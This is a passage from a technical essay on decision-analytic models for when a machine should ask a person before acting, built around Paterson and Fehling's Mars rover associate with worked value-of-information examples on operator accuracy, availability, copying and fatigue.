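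Their own solution, the decision analysis network, changes what the arrows mean. An arrow from a test decision to its result specifies that only the choice "yes" reveals the result. Other arrows carry a table of forbidden combinations, such as choosing an advanced reactor after a bad result. The network has no artificial values or informational arrows, and the analyst does not have to fix the order of the tests. Its size grows in proportion to the number of tests, and Díez and colleagues solved problems with up to 12. Bermejo, Díez Vegas and Luque Gallego (2018) point out in a later paper, also titled *Decision analysis networks*, that every influence diagram has an equivalent in this notation.

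Díez and colleagues compare their networks with five other remedies and claim that nobody had used any of the five in a real application. They developed theirs for a real medical problem, deciding which of six tests to use to find out how far a lung cancer has spread. But they were judging their own invention, and one entry in the comparison is doubtful. They list Smith, Holtzman and Matheson's method as needing no artificial values, while Bielza and colleagues count the "no report" value among the drawbacks that the method does not remove.

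The choice of notation matters much less for a single optional report, because the "no report" value adds one row to one table and any program that solves ordinary influence diagrams can handle it.

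## The diagram for asking a person before acting

A diagram for an optional test can also represent a machine's choice of whether to ask a person. The person's answer replaces the test result, and its value is "no report" when the machine doesn't ask. Paterson and Fehling built their Mars rover system around this choice. They presented the work at a 1992 conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence, although the online copy is dated 2013.

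Paterson and Fehling called their design an associate system, meaning software that shares a task with a person and adjusts its own part to the circumstances. An earlier example was the US Air Force's Pilot's Associate. The expert systems of the time had a fixed role, either acting alone or giving advice. They argued that people are good at forming judgements from large amounts of information but poor at applying rules consistently, and that the reverse is true of computers. An associate should therefore work out, case by case, whether a person's judgement is worth the trouble of getting it.

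### Two decisions in one diagram

Their general diagram has ten nodes. The table shows what each node represents in the example of the rover at the field of rocks. The rover can now send its picture to an operator before it chooses a route.

| General diagram | Crossing example | Parents in the crossing example |
|---|---|---|
| World | Rocks | none |
| AssocObs (the machine's observations) | Reading | Rocks |
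| Consult | Ask | Reading |
| HumanObs (the person's observations) | Answer | Rocks, Ask |
| Situation | Probability that the rocks are large | Reading, Answer |
| Action | Route | Situation |
| Outcome and ActCost (the cost of acting) | Driving time | Rocks, Route |
| ConsCost (the cost of consulting) | Waiting time | Ask |
| Value | Minus the total hours | Driving time, Waiting time |

The World node affects what the machine observes, what the person observes and how well the action turns out. No arrow leads from World into either decision, so the machine has to rely on reports.

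Because of the arrow from AssocObs into Consult, the machine can ask after some observations and not after others.

The chance node HumanObs represents the person's answer. The person may observe the world directly or may have only the data that the machine sends. Either way, somebody has to estimate how often the person gives each answer in each state of the world. Paterson and Fehling warn designers not to underestimate how much work this takes.

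Situation is a deterministic node that represents the procedure the machine uses to combine its own observations with the person's. Action depends on the result. An ordinary influence diagram does not need this node, because an analyst could draw arrows from both sets of observations straight into Action, and solving the diagram would then find the best action for each combination of observations. With Situation in between, the machine can act only on the procedure's output. This can save a lot of computing, since a single probability may replace a long list of observations, but the quality of the policy is then limited by the quality of the procedure.

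The cost of consulting has its own node, which Paterson and Fehling say should cover both the burden on the person and the delay to the machine. The value node represents the user's preferences, so a machine following the best policy would ask when the user could expect to be better off for it, even with the interruption.

Consult and Action belong in one diagram because an answer is useful only if it might change the action. A designer who wrote separate rules for when to ask and how to act could easily produce a machine that asks questions whose answers don't change what it does.

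### A rover manager in orbit

Paterson and Fehling's system, the Mars Rover Manager's Associate, was meant to run on a communications satellite orbiting Mars. It would direct several small rovers under the supervision of a human manager on Earth. Planning in orbit would allow the rovers to be lighter and cheaper, and each could use information the others had gathered about the terrain.

The rovers would be short of time rather than energy. Their generators would run on radioactive material for two to five years and could not be turned down while a rover stood still, so the power from an idle hour would be lost as heat. Paterson and Fehling give a signal's round trip as 10 to 45 minutes, depending on the two planets' positions. This agrees well with NASA's *Speaking Percy's Language*, which gives 3 to 22 minutes for a one-way command.

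In their rock-field scenario, the manager's associate chooses how wide a detour a rover should take, with only rough satellite estimates of the field's size. It can have the rover's software interpret a picture of the rocks, and it can also send the picture to Earth for people to interpret. The total time to the next site, the only thing that counts, amounts to:

total time = distance in the field / speed in the field + distance on the plain / speed on the plain + delay from asking

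A wider detour reduces the distance in the field and increases the distance on the plain.

Paterson and Fehling solved this diagram with several sets of numbers. They report that the best policies included both asking and acting alone, depending on the system's beliefs about the terrain, its own skill at reading pictures and the person's skill. But they print neither the numbers nor the solved policies, so a reader cannot check how often the system asked or how much time it saved. They also say that tests of human managers would be needed, but report none. Their paper shows how to set up the problem but provides little evidence about how well such a system would perform.

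The system was part of a larger demonstration with a company called ISX. *The Ground Vehicle Manager's Associate* (Edwards, Burnard and colleagues, 1994) describes what was probably the same project, in which ISX's software supervised robotic vehicles on a simulated planetary surface. When something needed attention, the software used rules to judge how useful each response would be and whether to carry it out or leave it to the human manager. Edwards and colleagues call their decision analysis module "fairly primitive" and say that its models were difficult to build and revise. They also found it hard to say which features of such a system help, because controlled experiments in this field are costly and complex.

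Real rovers have since faced both of the scenario's choices. In 2023, NASA's Perseverance rover, operated by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), reached a dense boulder field about half a kilometre wide. According to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023), going around it would have taken weeks, so the operators sent the rover through. It steered itself between the boulders over six days of driving. Its path was 759 metres long instead of the planned 520, mostly because it had to avoid rocks not visible from orbit.

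Perseverance also used to stop and wait for people. Small errors in its estimate of its position built up as it drove, and when it could no longer rule out being near dangerous ground, it might end the drive early. It then sent a panorama to Earth, where specialists matched it to images taken from orbit. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) puts the wait at a day or more. The signal's travel time is a small part of that, so a designer who counted only travel time as the delay would have the rover consult people far too often. Paterson and Fehling pointed out that human analysis would make the delay longer and less certain. Since February 2026 the rover has been able to match the images itself in about two minutes. In the diagram, the engineers improved the machine's own observations until a person's answer was no longer worth a day's wait.

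### Which uncertainties to keep

To keep the path scenario small enough to solve, Paterson and Fehling have the system first use a chart called a tornado diagram to find which uncertainties matter most.

Clemen and Reilly, in *Making Hard Decisions*, a textbook, demonstrate the method on a small airline whose owner is thinking of buying another plane. He gives each quantity a low, a base and a high value. With every quantity at its base value, the plane would earn $9,975 a year. He then moves one quantity at a time to its low and high values, leaving the rest alone, and notes how far the profit moves. These are the results for five of the ten quantities:

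| Quantity | Low and high values | Profit at low value | Profit at high value | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats filled on scheduled flights | 40%, 60% | −$10,025 | $29,975 | $40,000 |
| Operating cost per hour | $230, $260 | $21,975 | −$2,025 | $24,000 |
| Hours flown | 500, 1,000 | −$2,775 | $18,475 | $21,250 |
| Share of charter flights | 45%, 70% | $6,975 | $21,975 | $15,000 |
| Price of the plane | $85,000, $90,000 | $10,090 | $9,860 | $230 |

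If he draws each range as a horizontal bar, with the widest at the top, the chart is shaped like a funnel. Here he would see from it that he should spend his time on the number of seats he can fill rather than on haggling over the price.

Paterson and Fehling's system draws a chart like this for each combination of decisions. It ranks the quantities by their contribution to the total variance and keeps the largest contributors until together they account for a set share of it, such as 95 per cent. It fixes the others at their base values. One simple measure of a quantity's contribution is the square of the width of its bar. By that measure, the airline's owner would keep six of his ten quantities. With three values each, this cuts the number of combinations from 59,049 to 729.

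In Paterson and Fehling's chart for the rover, rock size has the widest bar. They call this fortunate because the software and the person can both report on the rocks. The width of the field also matters a lot, but neither report covers it. The chart does not show the value of learning the width, which would take a separate value-of-information calculation.

A tornado diagram varies one quantity at a time, so it may not show what happens when several change together. If the airline filled 48 per cent of its seats instead of 50, or if operating costs rose from $245 to $250 an hour, either change alone would reduce the profit to $5,975, still more than the $4,200 the owner could earn by leaving his money in the bank. If both happened, the profit would be only $1,975, and he would be better off leaving the money in the bank.

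A quantity that matters only in combination with another may have no bar. Suppose poor grip adds ten hours to a crossing over large rocks and nothing to one over small rocks. If "small" is the base value for the rocks, changing the grip has no effect on the time, so the system would fix the grip at "good". But if the grip is poor half the time, crossing after a reading of "small" takes 7.0 hours on average, not 6.29. The system would therefore underestimate both the risk of crossing and the value of a second opinion on the rocks.

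The widest bar in the chart can also belong to an uncertainty that has no effect on the choice of route, such as a dust storm that might delay the rover by up to a day whichever route it took.

Analysts can allow for joint effects by varying several quantities together. *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (2012) recommends the one-at-a-time method for finding the critical variables and the joint method for judging how robust the whole model is. Global methods vary all the inputs at once and calculate how much of the variation in the result comes from each, including its combined effects with others. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, reviewed more than 100 articles that put a value on the flexibility to delay, expand or abandon an investment. Most relied on changing one input at a time, and few used a global method. *Spiderplots versus Tornado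 Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* defends the tornado diagram as a simple summary of many variables, best used with charts that give more detail about a few. Using the diagram this way is reasonable when a person will interpret it, but it is riskier to have a machine delete variables automatically because their bars are short.

### When the rover should ask

The crossing example can supply the kind of numbers that Paterson and Fehling left out. Suppose an operator reads the picture correctly with probability 0.9, whatever the size of the rocks. Given the size of the rocks, the operator's errors are independent of the software's. Asking takes half an hour, which is within the range of signal delays to Mars.

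There are four possible combinations of reading and answer. Bayes' rule gives the probability of large rocks after each, and the average time for a crossing follows from that:

| Reading | Answer | How often | Probability of large rocks | Hours to cross | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | small | 0.44 | 0.02 | 4.29 | cross |
| small | large | 0.12 | 0.60 | 13.60 | detour |
| large | small | 0.14 | 0.23 | 7.66 | cross |
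| large | large | 0.30 | 0.96 | 19.36 | detour |

The detour always takes 8 hours, so the best route is the one that the operator's answer points to in all four cases. Once the rover has asked, its own reading makes no difference to the route. But the reading still matters, because it determines whether the rover should ask at all:

| | After "small" | After "large" |
|---|---|---|
| Average hours without asking | 6.29 | 8.00 |
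| Average hours with the answer, leaving out the wait | 5.09 | 7.89 |
| Value of the answer | 1.20 | 0.11 |
| Cost of asking | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best choice | ask | detour without asking |

*Value of Information* (2026) applies the same rule to software agents that can put questions to their users. The agent subtracts the cost of each possible question from the value of its answer, asks the question with the largest positive difference, and acts at once if there is none. For the rover, there is only one question, and the policies compare as follows:

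| When the rover asks | Average hours |
|---|---|
| Never | 7.04 |
| Always | 6.82 |
| Only after "small" | 6.65 |
| Only after "large" | 7.21 |

This result may seem backwards, because the rover is more sure that its software is right after "small" (86 per cent) than after "large" (73 per cent). But the rover would do worse than with no operator if it asked whenever it was less than 80 per cent sure, a rule a designer might reasonably have chosen. It would ask only after "large" and average 7.21 hours.

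Confidence is a poor guide here because the two possible mistakes waste different amounts of time. Crossing large rocks takes 12 hours longer than driving around them, while driving around small rocks takes only 4 hours longer than crossing them. Take 700 trips on which the software has reported "small". The rocks are large on 100 of them, and without help the rover would cross every time. The operator spots 90 of the 100 and saves 12 hours on each, or 1,080 hours. The operator also mistakes small rocks for large on 60 of the other 600 trips, which wastes 4 hours on each, or 240 hours. The net gain is 840 hours over 700 trips, or 1.2 hours per trip.

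Among 1,100 trips on which the software has reported "large", 300 have small rocks. Without help, the rover would detour on every trip. The operator recognises the small rocks on 270 of the 300 trips and saves 4 hours on each, which again makes 1,080 hours. But on 80 of the other 800 trips, the operator mistakes large rocks for small and sends the rover into them, losing 12 hours each time. These mistakes lose 960 hours in total, so the net saving is 120 hours over 1,100 trips, or about 0.11 hours per trip.

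Crossing and driving around take equally long when the probability of large rocks is 0.25, so an answer changes the rover's decision only if it moves the probability past that point. After "small" the probability is 0.14, not far below 0.25, and an answer of "large" raises it to 0.60, so the rover should drive around. After "large" the probability is 0.73, and an answer of "small" lowers it only to 0.23. The rover should then cross, but crossing is so slightly better than the detour that the answer has hardly helped.

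Confidence can be enough when all mistakes cost the same. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), a robot that has failed at a task can carry out the repair that fits its own diagnosis, or ask a person one question first. A wrong repair costs 10 units more than a right one, whatever the fault was. The person answers correctly 80 per cent of the time, gives an uninformative answer 15 per cent of the time and is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If *p* is the probability that the robot's diagnosis is right and a question costs 3 units, the expected costs are:

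acting at once: 11 − 10p

asking first: 6 − 1.5p

The robot should ask if its accuracy, *p*, is below about 0.59. At 40 per cent accuracy, asking costs 5.4 units and acting costs 7.0. At 80 per cent, asking costs 4.8 and acting costs 3.0. Here the less accurate robot should ask, as most people would expect. The formula leaves out how much is at stake in a particular diagnosis, which doesn't matter for this robot but would make the formula unreliable for the rover.

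The rover's policy is the same whether the signal delay is 10 minutes or 45. Either wait is longer than the 0.11 hours that an answer is worth after "large" and shorter than the 1.2 hours it is worth after "small", so the rover should ask only after "small". But if the operators needed a day to reply, as Perseverance's did, the rover should never ask.

### Combining the two reports badly

All these figures assume that the rover weighs the two reports correctly. In Paterson and Fehling's diagram, that is the job of the Situation node, and designers may well prefer something simpler than Bayes' rule. The table compares four procedures. In each case the rover knows which procedure it will use and chooses the best policy for asking:

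| Procedure | Value after "small" | Value after "large" | Best policy for asking | Average hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1.20 | 0.11 | only after "small" | 6.65 |
| Assume large rocks if either report says "large" | 1.20 | 0 | only after "small" | 6.65 |
| Assume small rocks if either report says "small" | 0 | 0.11 | never | 7.04 |
| Ignore the operator | 0 | 0 | never | 7.04 |

The cautious procedure does no harm in this example. It goes wrong only when the software reports "large" and the operator answers "small", and a rover that asks selectively never asks after a reading of "large". The optimistic procedure makes the operator useless because it discards the most important warning, an answer of "large" after a reading of "small".

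According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), the information in an answer cannot have positive value unless it changes a machine's beliefs, its permissions, or how it values its actions. A correctly drawn diagram therefore keeps the machine from asking the user pointless questions.

The protection fails if the procedure in the diagram differs from the one in the machine. Suppose the designers used Bayes' rule to work out when the rover should ask, but a different team gave it the optimistic procedure. The rover would wait half an hour for an operator after every reading of "small" and then cross whatever the answer was. It would average 7.32 hours, compared with 7.04 if it never asked.

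The procedure also has to handle a missing answer from the operator. If it treated a missing answer as "small", a rover that never asked would cross every field, taking 10.4 hours on average.

A procedure can weigh the reports correctly and still pass on too little information. Suppose it passes only the more probable size to Action. With the figures used so far, the rover would still choose the right route. But in a region where only 30 per cent of fields have large rocks, a reading of "small" followed by an answer of "large" would give large rocks a probability of 0.49. The procedure would output "small" and the rover would cross, taking 11.9 hours on average when it could have driven around in 8. The right route depends on whether the probability of large rocks is above 0.25, but the output "small" shows only that it is below 0.5.

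The hardest mistake to notice is to treat the two reports as independent when they are not. The operator and the software look at the same picture, and a shadow that misleads one may mislead the other. In each row below, the software is right 80 per cent of the time and the operator 90 per cent, but their errors coincide to different degrees:

| When the operator errs | Value after "small" | Value after "large" | Best policy for asking | Average hours |
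|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on pictures that the software also misreads | 0.86 | 0.55 | always | 6.82 |
| Independently of the software | 1.20 | 0.11 | only after "small" | 6.65 |
| Only on pictures that the software reads correctly | 1.29 | 0 | only after "small" | 6.60 |

When the errors coincide, the operator misses half of the large rocks that the software missed, so the operator's answer is worth less after "small". It is worth more after "large", because an operator who disagrees with that report is always right. Designers who wrongly assumed that the errors were independent would have the rover ask only after "small". They would expect it to average 6.65 hours, but it would average 6.84, so about half of the expected benefit from asking would disappear. The rover would also underestimate the chance of large rocks after two reports of "small", calculating it as 1 in 55 when the true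 figure would be 1 in 13.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) works out the cost of this mistake for a person who combines their own estimate of a quantity with an estimate from an AI system. Precision is a measure of how accurate an estimate is. If τ₀, τH and τA are the precisions of the person's prior belief, their own signal and the AI's signal, and T is the sum of the three, the expected loss is:

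1/T + 2λτA/T²

The first term is the loss if the signals are independent. The second is the penalty for counting shared evidence twice, which grows with λ and disappears when λ is zero. λ reflects how much the two signals overlap.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, also show that when people and machines tend to err on different cases, a decision-maker can find a way to combine their judgements that is sure to improve expected utility, even without knowing exactly how good each source is. They add that, in practice, people routinely fail to benefit from a model's useful predictions.

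An influence diagram can represent shared errors with one more arrow, from Reading to Answer. Paterson and Fehling's description allows this, since the person can see the machine's observations as well as the world. The table for Answer then needs a row for each combination of rocks and reading, so measuring the operator's overall accuracy is no longer enough. Testers have to show the operators the same pictures as the software and record, for each picture, whether the operator and the software were both wrong.

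## Modelling how reliable, available and costly the person is

Designers need more than records of when the operator and the software err together. The operator may be asleep when a picture arrives, or busy with another rover. An answer may take half an hour or a day, and the operator could have spent the time on something else. The diagram for consulting a person has to represent all of this with two nodes, one for the answer and one for the cost of asking.

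These numbers matter most after the software has reported "small", because the person's answer is worth most then. Without help, the rover would cross the field and have a 1 in 7 chance of meeting large rocks.

### How accurate the person must be

Suppose the operator is right with probability q, whatever the size of the rocks and independently of the software. Recognising large rocks saves the rover 12 hours, and mistaking small rocks for large ones wastes 4. The value of the answer, in hours, is therefore:

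(1/7) × q × 12 − (6/7) × (1 − q) × 4 = (36q − 24) / 7

This holds if q is above 2/3. At lower accuracies, crossing is still the better route after an answer of "large", so the answer is worth nothing.

| Operator's accuracy | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in hours | 0 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.71 |

If asking takes half an hour, the operator must be right about 76 per cent of the time for asking to be worthwhile. The software is right 80 per cent of the time, so a second opinion can be worth having even if it is slightly less reliable than the first.

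Two operators with the same overall accuracy can give answers of different value. One might recognise 95 per cent of large rocks but only 75 per cent of small ones, and another the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both would score 85 per cent. But after a reading of "small", the first operator's answer is worth 0.77 hours and the second's is worth 1.11. The first operator's is worth less because he or she mistakes more small rocks for large ones, and at this point small rocks are six times as likely as large ones.

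Paterson and Fehling planned to get such figures by testing mission controllers on how well they identified each class of surface feature. They would have tested the rover's own software in a similar way.

Upcroft, Ridley and colleagues used human operators as sensors alongside robots (*Multi-level state estimation in an outdoor decentralised sensor network*, 2008). In related work, Kaupp, Makarenko and colleagues ran an outdoor calibration experiment in which several people judged distances and directions (*Adaptive human sensor model in sensor networks*, 2005). The researchers averaged the results to get a starting model for any operator.

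The same group argued in *Operators as information sources in sensor networks* (2005) that operators should report raw observations and leave a probabilistic model to interpret them. This advice is sensible for the rover too. An operator who knows that most fields in the region have small rocks may lean towards "small" when a picture is unclear. The rover already allows for how common small rocks are, so if it relied on that answer it would count the same fact twice.

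The number of probabilities to estimate grows quickly with the number of things a person might confuse. With two sizes of rock, the operator's table has two separate probabilities, but with ten types of object it would have 90. Muesing's (2019) thesis on surveillance systems, *Fully Bayesian Human-Machine Data Fusion for Robust Dynamic Target Surveillance and Characterization*, avoids this growth by using the same few probabilities for every type of target. In tests, this simplification lost little or no noticeable information, but the operators were simulated, and real people may find some pairs of targets much harder to tell apart than others.

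### When no answer comes

Suppose the operator is right 90 per cent of the time but answers only with probability a, and the rover waits half an hour either way. If no answer comes, the rover crosses, as it would have done without asking. Asking then gains 1.2a − 0.5 hours on average, so the operator must answer at least 42 per cent of the time for asking to be worthwhile.

This limit depends on how soon the rover can detect that nobody will answer. If it could detect immediately that no operator was on duty, it would lose nothing from a failed attempt, and asking would be worthwhile however rarely operators were there. If it waited two hours before giving up, operators would have to answer at least 74 per cent of the time for asking to be worthwhile.

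Giving up early can make a slow service worth using. Suppose nine answers in ten take half an hour and the tenth takes ten hours. The average wait is 1.45 hours, which is more than an answer is worth, so a rover shouldn't ask if it would always wait for the answer. But a rover that gives up after half an hour gets an answer 90 per cent of the time and gains an average of 0.58 hours per question.

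The lack of an answer can also be evidence about the rocks. If operators hesitate over pictures of large rocks, they might answer 90 per cent of the time when the rocks are small and 50 per cent when they are large. If the reading is "small" and nobody answers, the probability of large rocks would then be 0.45, and the rover should drive around. Paterson and Fehling's diagram needs separate values for "nobody asked" and "nobody answered" to allow for this, because the procedure that combines the reports does not take the decision to ask as an input.

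Availability matters even more when a robot gets help from the people around it instead of a dedicated supervisor. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011) model this situation in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*. In their model, the probability that a robot receives an observation from a person depends on both that person's availability and their accuracy.

### Information that the person may not have

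People can be available and still not know the answer. Sarne and Grosz (2007), in *Estimating Information Value in Collaborative Multi-Agent Planning Systems*, allow for this in software for Coordinators, a DARPA project to help military units adapt their plans. Each unit's leader has a program that manages the schedule, but the leader may have information that the program lacks. For instance, a leader who has noticed a change in the weather may already know that the next task will fail.

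The program should interrupt the leader if:

P(leader knows) × V > cost of interrupting

V is the value of learning how the next task will turn out:

V = Σ P(outcome) × (quality of the best schedule if the program learns the outcome now − quality if it learns the outcome only as the task runs)

A program that does not ask how long a person's task will take will still find out eventually, so asking only gets it the answer sooner. While it waits, it can also update its estimate from the time that has passed. In one of Sarne and Grosz's examples, a trip to buy wine for a dinner party takes 16, 20 or 24 minutes, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. If the shopper has not finished after 16 minutes, the probabilities of 20 and 24 minutes rise to 2/3 and 1/3, and the program can adjust the schedule.

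A person's answer can be useless to a rover that can find out for itself later. Suppose the rover could recognise large rocks after an hour in the field and take another hour to drive back out. Trying to cross a field of large rocks would then take 10 hours, including the 8-hour detour, instead of 20. After a reading of "small" and an answer of "large", trying to cross would take 7.6 hours on average, which is still better than an immediate detour. No answer could change the route, so the rover should not ask.

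Calculating V takes a lot of computation because the program must work out new schedules for every possible outcome. For a task with three possible durations and nine possible levels of quality, the basic method calls the scheduling software 57 times. Sarne and Grosz reduce the number of calls by identifying outcomes for which early news has no value because it would not change anybody's schedule. They tested this on 2,093 problems. With nine levels of quality, their best method needed on average 23 per cent more calls than the theoretical minimum.

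Sarne and Grosz also ran the project's simulation with and without the part of the program that decides when to interrupt, with software playing the leader. Results improved greatly when the leader's information changed the schedule. Often the information changed nothing and the interruption made the result worse, but the gains outweighed these losses. Sarne and Grosz give no figures for the overall gain. They also leave to other work the two quantities that describe the person: the probability that the leader has the information and the cost of interrupting.

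A good rule for when to ask can produce many questions that look unnecessary afterwards. A rover that asks after every reading of "small" waits half an hour each time and changes its route after only 21 per cent of the answers, but asking still saves time on average.

### What an interruption costs

Half an hour of a rover's time is easy to compare with a detour, but either is harder to compare with half an hour of an operator's attention. Paterson and Fehling's general diagram allows for the operator's burden, but their rover scenario accounts only for the delay.

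In *Measuring human-robot team effectiveness to determine an appropriate autonomy level* (2008), Kaupp and Makarenko treat the cost of asking a person a question as a setting that determines how independent a robot is. The higher the cost, the less often the robot asks. They had a robot navigate a set of simulated worlds, with software supplying the human input, and used the results to choose suitable settings for three example missions, so nobody had to estimate the cost directly. Each setting is a compromise between the robot's performance and the amount of human input.

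For the rover at the field of rocks, there are only three different outcomes:

| Cost per question, in hours | When the rover asks | Questions per 100 fields | Average hours, leaving out the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.11 | always | 100 | 6.32 |
| 0.11 to 1.20 | only after "small" | 56 | 6.37 |
| Above 1.20 | never | 0 | 7.04 |

Over 100 fields, the 56 questions after "small" save about 67 hours of driving, while the other 44 save about 5. A manager may find it easier to choose a row from this table than to say what an operator's attention is worth, but the choice still implies a value for it. Anyone who picks the middle row is treating a question as equivalent to between 7 and 72 minutes of the rover's time.

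*Decision-theoretic human-robot communication* (Kaupp and Makarenko, 2008) reports a user study of a robot that combines its own observations with those of human operators and asks an operator only when the expected benefit of an answer exceeds its cost. In the study, this approach did better than conventional teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot remotely, on performance, operator workload and usability. Kaupp's doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Human-Robot Information Fusion* (2008), reports a user study of the system and a quantitative evaluation of the human-robot team.

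In a later journal paper, *Human–robot communication for collaborative decision making* (Kaupp, Makarenko and Durrant-Whyte, 2010), participants navigated a simulated robot with both systems. The robot that asked questions again had advantages in performance, workload and usability, and in how participants perceived it. But the paper's conclusion is more qualified, in that teleoperation may still be preferable for some missions, depending on their priorities.

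Teleoperation is a weak baseline for workload because it keeps the operator busy all the time. The comparison supports letting a robot drive itself and ask for help occasionally, but it does not show that calculating the value of information works better than a simpler rule, such as asking whenever the robot is unsure.

### Several robots and one operator

When robots share an operator, how long one waits for an answer depends on how many others are ahead of it. Suppose each rover already in the queue adds a quarter of an hour to the usual half-hour wait. After a reading of "small", a rover gains by joining the queue if at most two others are ahead of it, since a third would bring the wait to 1.25 hours. But a rover that counts only its own wait will ask too often, because it ignores the delay its question causes for rovers behind it.

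Jiang and Wang (2019), in *Respect Your Emotion*, simulated ten robots that search for objects with the help of one operator. The area has 1,000 cells, of which 100 contain an object. In each cell, a robot can either accept its sensor's reading or ask the operator. Jiang and Wang assume that the operator is always right. A central program decides which requests to accept and in what order, giving priority to the robots that would lose most by waiting.

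Write p for the probability that the robot is right, m for the cost of a mistake and h for the cost of the operator's help. Under the expected-value rule, the robot asks if:

(1 − p) × m − h > 0

Jiang and Wang compare this with a rule based on regret theory, which tries to describe how people choose. The robot asks if:

(1 − w(p)) × Q(m − h) − w(p) × Q(h) > 0

Here m − h is the team's regret if it does not ask and the robot is wrong, and h is its regret if it asks and the robot would have been right anyway. The function Q gives extra weight to large regrets, and w represents how people distort probabilities. If Q and w leave their inputs unchanged, the two rules are the same.

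The penalty for a mistake is 30 units. In the first condition, the sensors are right 70 per cent of the time, and the penalty for using the operator's help is 1.5 units multiplied by the robot's place in the queue. In the second, the sensors are no better than chance, and the robot has a tired operator, whose tiredness raises the multiplier to 10.

| Condition | Rule | Average queue | Requests served | Objects found | Time steps |
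|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better sensors, cheap help | Expected value | 2.3 | 349 | 66% | 168 |
| Better sensors, cheap help | Regret | 5.0 | 970 | 100% | 385 |
| Poor sensors, costly help | Expected value | 1.84 | 134 | 19% | 72 |
| Poor sensors, costly help | Regret | 0.8 | 44 | 15% | 58 |

The regret rule makes the team ask for help more often when the cost of help is low and less often when it is high. Jiang and Wang consider this an appealing way to balance workload and performance, and they argue that an operator would find it more acceptable. But no operator took part in the simulation, and the settings for Q and w came from a single participant in an earlier study.

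The team found every object, but with 970 requests for 1,000 cells, the operator was doing almost all the detection. Compared with the expected-value rule, the team made about 18 extra requests for each extra object it found. Those requests would also have prevented false alarms, which the model counts as equally costly as misses. Jiang and Wang report neither the false alarms nor the total cost, so their results do not establish which rule did better by the model's own measure. If misses matter more to a team than false alarms, its designers can assign misses a higher cost and keep the expected-value rule.

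### Answers that copy the machine

If operators can see the software's reading, they may sometimes just agree with it. Suppose an operator does this with probability s, and otherwise judges the picture independently and is right 90 per cent of the time. After a reading of "small", a copied answer is always "small", so the rover crosses as it would have done without asking. The value of asking falls to:

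1.2 × (1 − s)

At a cost of half an hour, asking stops being worthwhile when the operator copies more than 58 per cent of the time.

At this point a copied answer is worth no more than no answer, but copying is harder to notice. An operator who copies 60 per cent of the time is still right about 84 per cent of pictures. Designers who knew only that figure and assumed independence would value the answer at 0.89 hours. Its true value is 0.48 hours, slightly less than it costs.

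Successive answers from the same person can also be correlated. Someone who has just misidentified an object may well repeat the mistake at the next glance, so ten reports from one operator can be much weaker evidence than ten from different people. Muesing allows for both problems by modelling how an operator's reports depend on the machine's assessment and on the operator's previous report.

### People whose error rates change

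A person's error rate changes as they get tired or improve with practice. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites evidence that radiologists' recall, the share of the cases they were looking for that they found, fell from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 continuous mammogram readings. The paper belongs to a branch of machine learning in which a classifier learns when to pass a case to an expert. It describes existing methods as treating experts as "static oracles" and proposes one that accounts for how much work the expert has already done.

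If the rover's operator became 12 percentage points less accurate on both sizes of rock, the value of an answer after "small" would drop from 1.20 hours to 0.58. A rover that still used the old figure would be right to ask, but only by a small margin.

Paterson and Fehling intended to keep updating the estimates for both the people and the software during the mission. One simple method is to keep a tally. Designers who expect an operator to be right 90 per cent of the time might start with an imaginary record of nine right answers and one wrong, then add each real answer once somebody has checked it. The share of right answers is the current estimate of q. To make the tally follow changes in the operator, they can multiply the old counts by 0.95 before adding each new answer. In the long run, the counts then total about 20. The estimate falls sooner when the operator tires, but it also varies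 more by chance.

The rover can check only some of the operator's answers, and these give a misleading picture of the operator's accuracy. When the operator says "large", the rover drives around the field and never finds out whether the answer was right. It checks only answers of "small", by crossing. After a reading of "small", an operator with 90 per cent accuracy is right in about 98 per cent of the checked answers. Another operator might call half of all small rocks "large" and still be right in about 97 per cent of the checked answers.

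A low estimate can also stop the checking. If the simple tally starts at nine right and one wrong, three mistakes in the next five checked answers would reduce its estimate to 0.73. An answer would then appear to be worth only 0.34 hours, so the rover would stop asking. Even if the operator had just had a bad day, the rover would get no more answers with which to correct the estimate. Planners that look several questions ahead can account for what each question would reveal about the person.

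Some methods do not need anyone to check the answers. Kaupp, Makarenko and colleagues adapt their model of each operator during use. The truth is unknown at that stage, so they compare the operator's reports with the network's combined estimate. This appeared feasible in their simulations. Rosenthal and colleagues have a robot learn people's availability and accuracy while it carries out its task, and report that its estimates came close to the true values.

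The rover could learn about its operator in a similar way, by counting how often the operator answers "large" after the software gives a reading of "small". If the operator's errors are independent of the software's, this happens with probability (6 − 5q)/7, which is 21 per cent for an operator who is right 90 per cent of the time and 36 per cent for one who is right 70 per cent of the time. The rover can therefore estimate q from the count even if nobody ever sees the rocks.

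But this method makes copying look like accuracy. The operator who copies 60 per cent of the time would answer "large" after only 9 per cent of "small" readings, whereas a perfect operator would do so after 14 per cent. A program that assumed independence would rate the copying operator as faultless, and the rover would keep asking for answers that are not worth the wait. To detect the problem, testers need pictures for which they already know the right answer, such as those of fields that a rover has crossed. On pictures of large rocks that the software had labelled "small", an independent operator would be right 90 per cent of the time, and the copying operator only 36 per cent.

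## Asking when the machine is unsure what the person wants

The rover and its operator both want to lose as few hours as possible, so the rover only needs to ask about the rocks. A machine that works for somebody may also be unsure of that person's goal. In an influence diagram, the goal becomes a chance node and a parent of the value node. An analyst can calculate the value of an answer in the same way as before. But a wrong model of the person is now more dangerous, because the machine uses it to judge whether what the person says should change what it does.

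### LookOut's two thresholds

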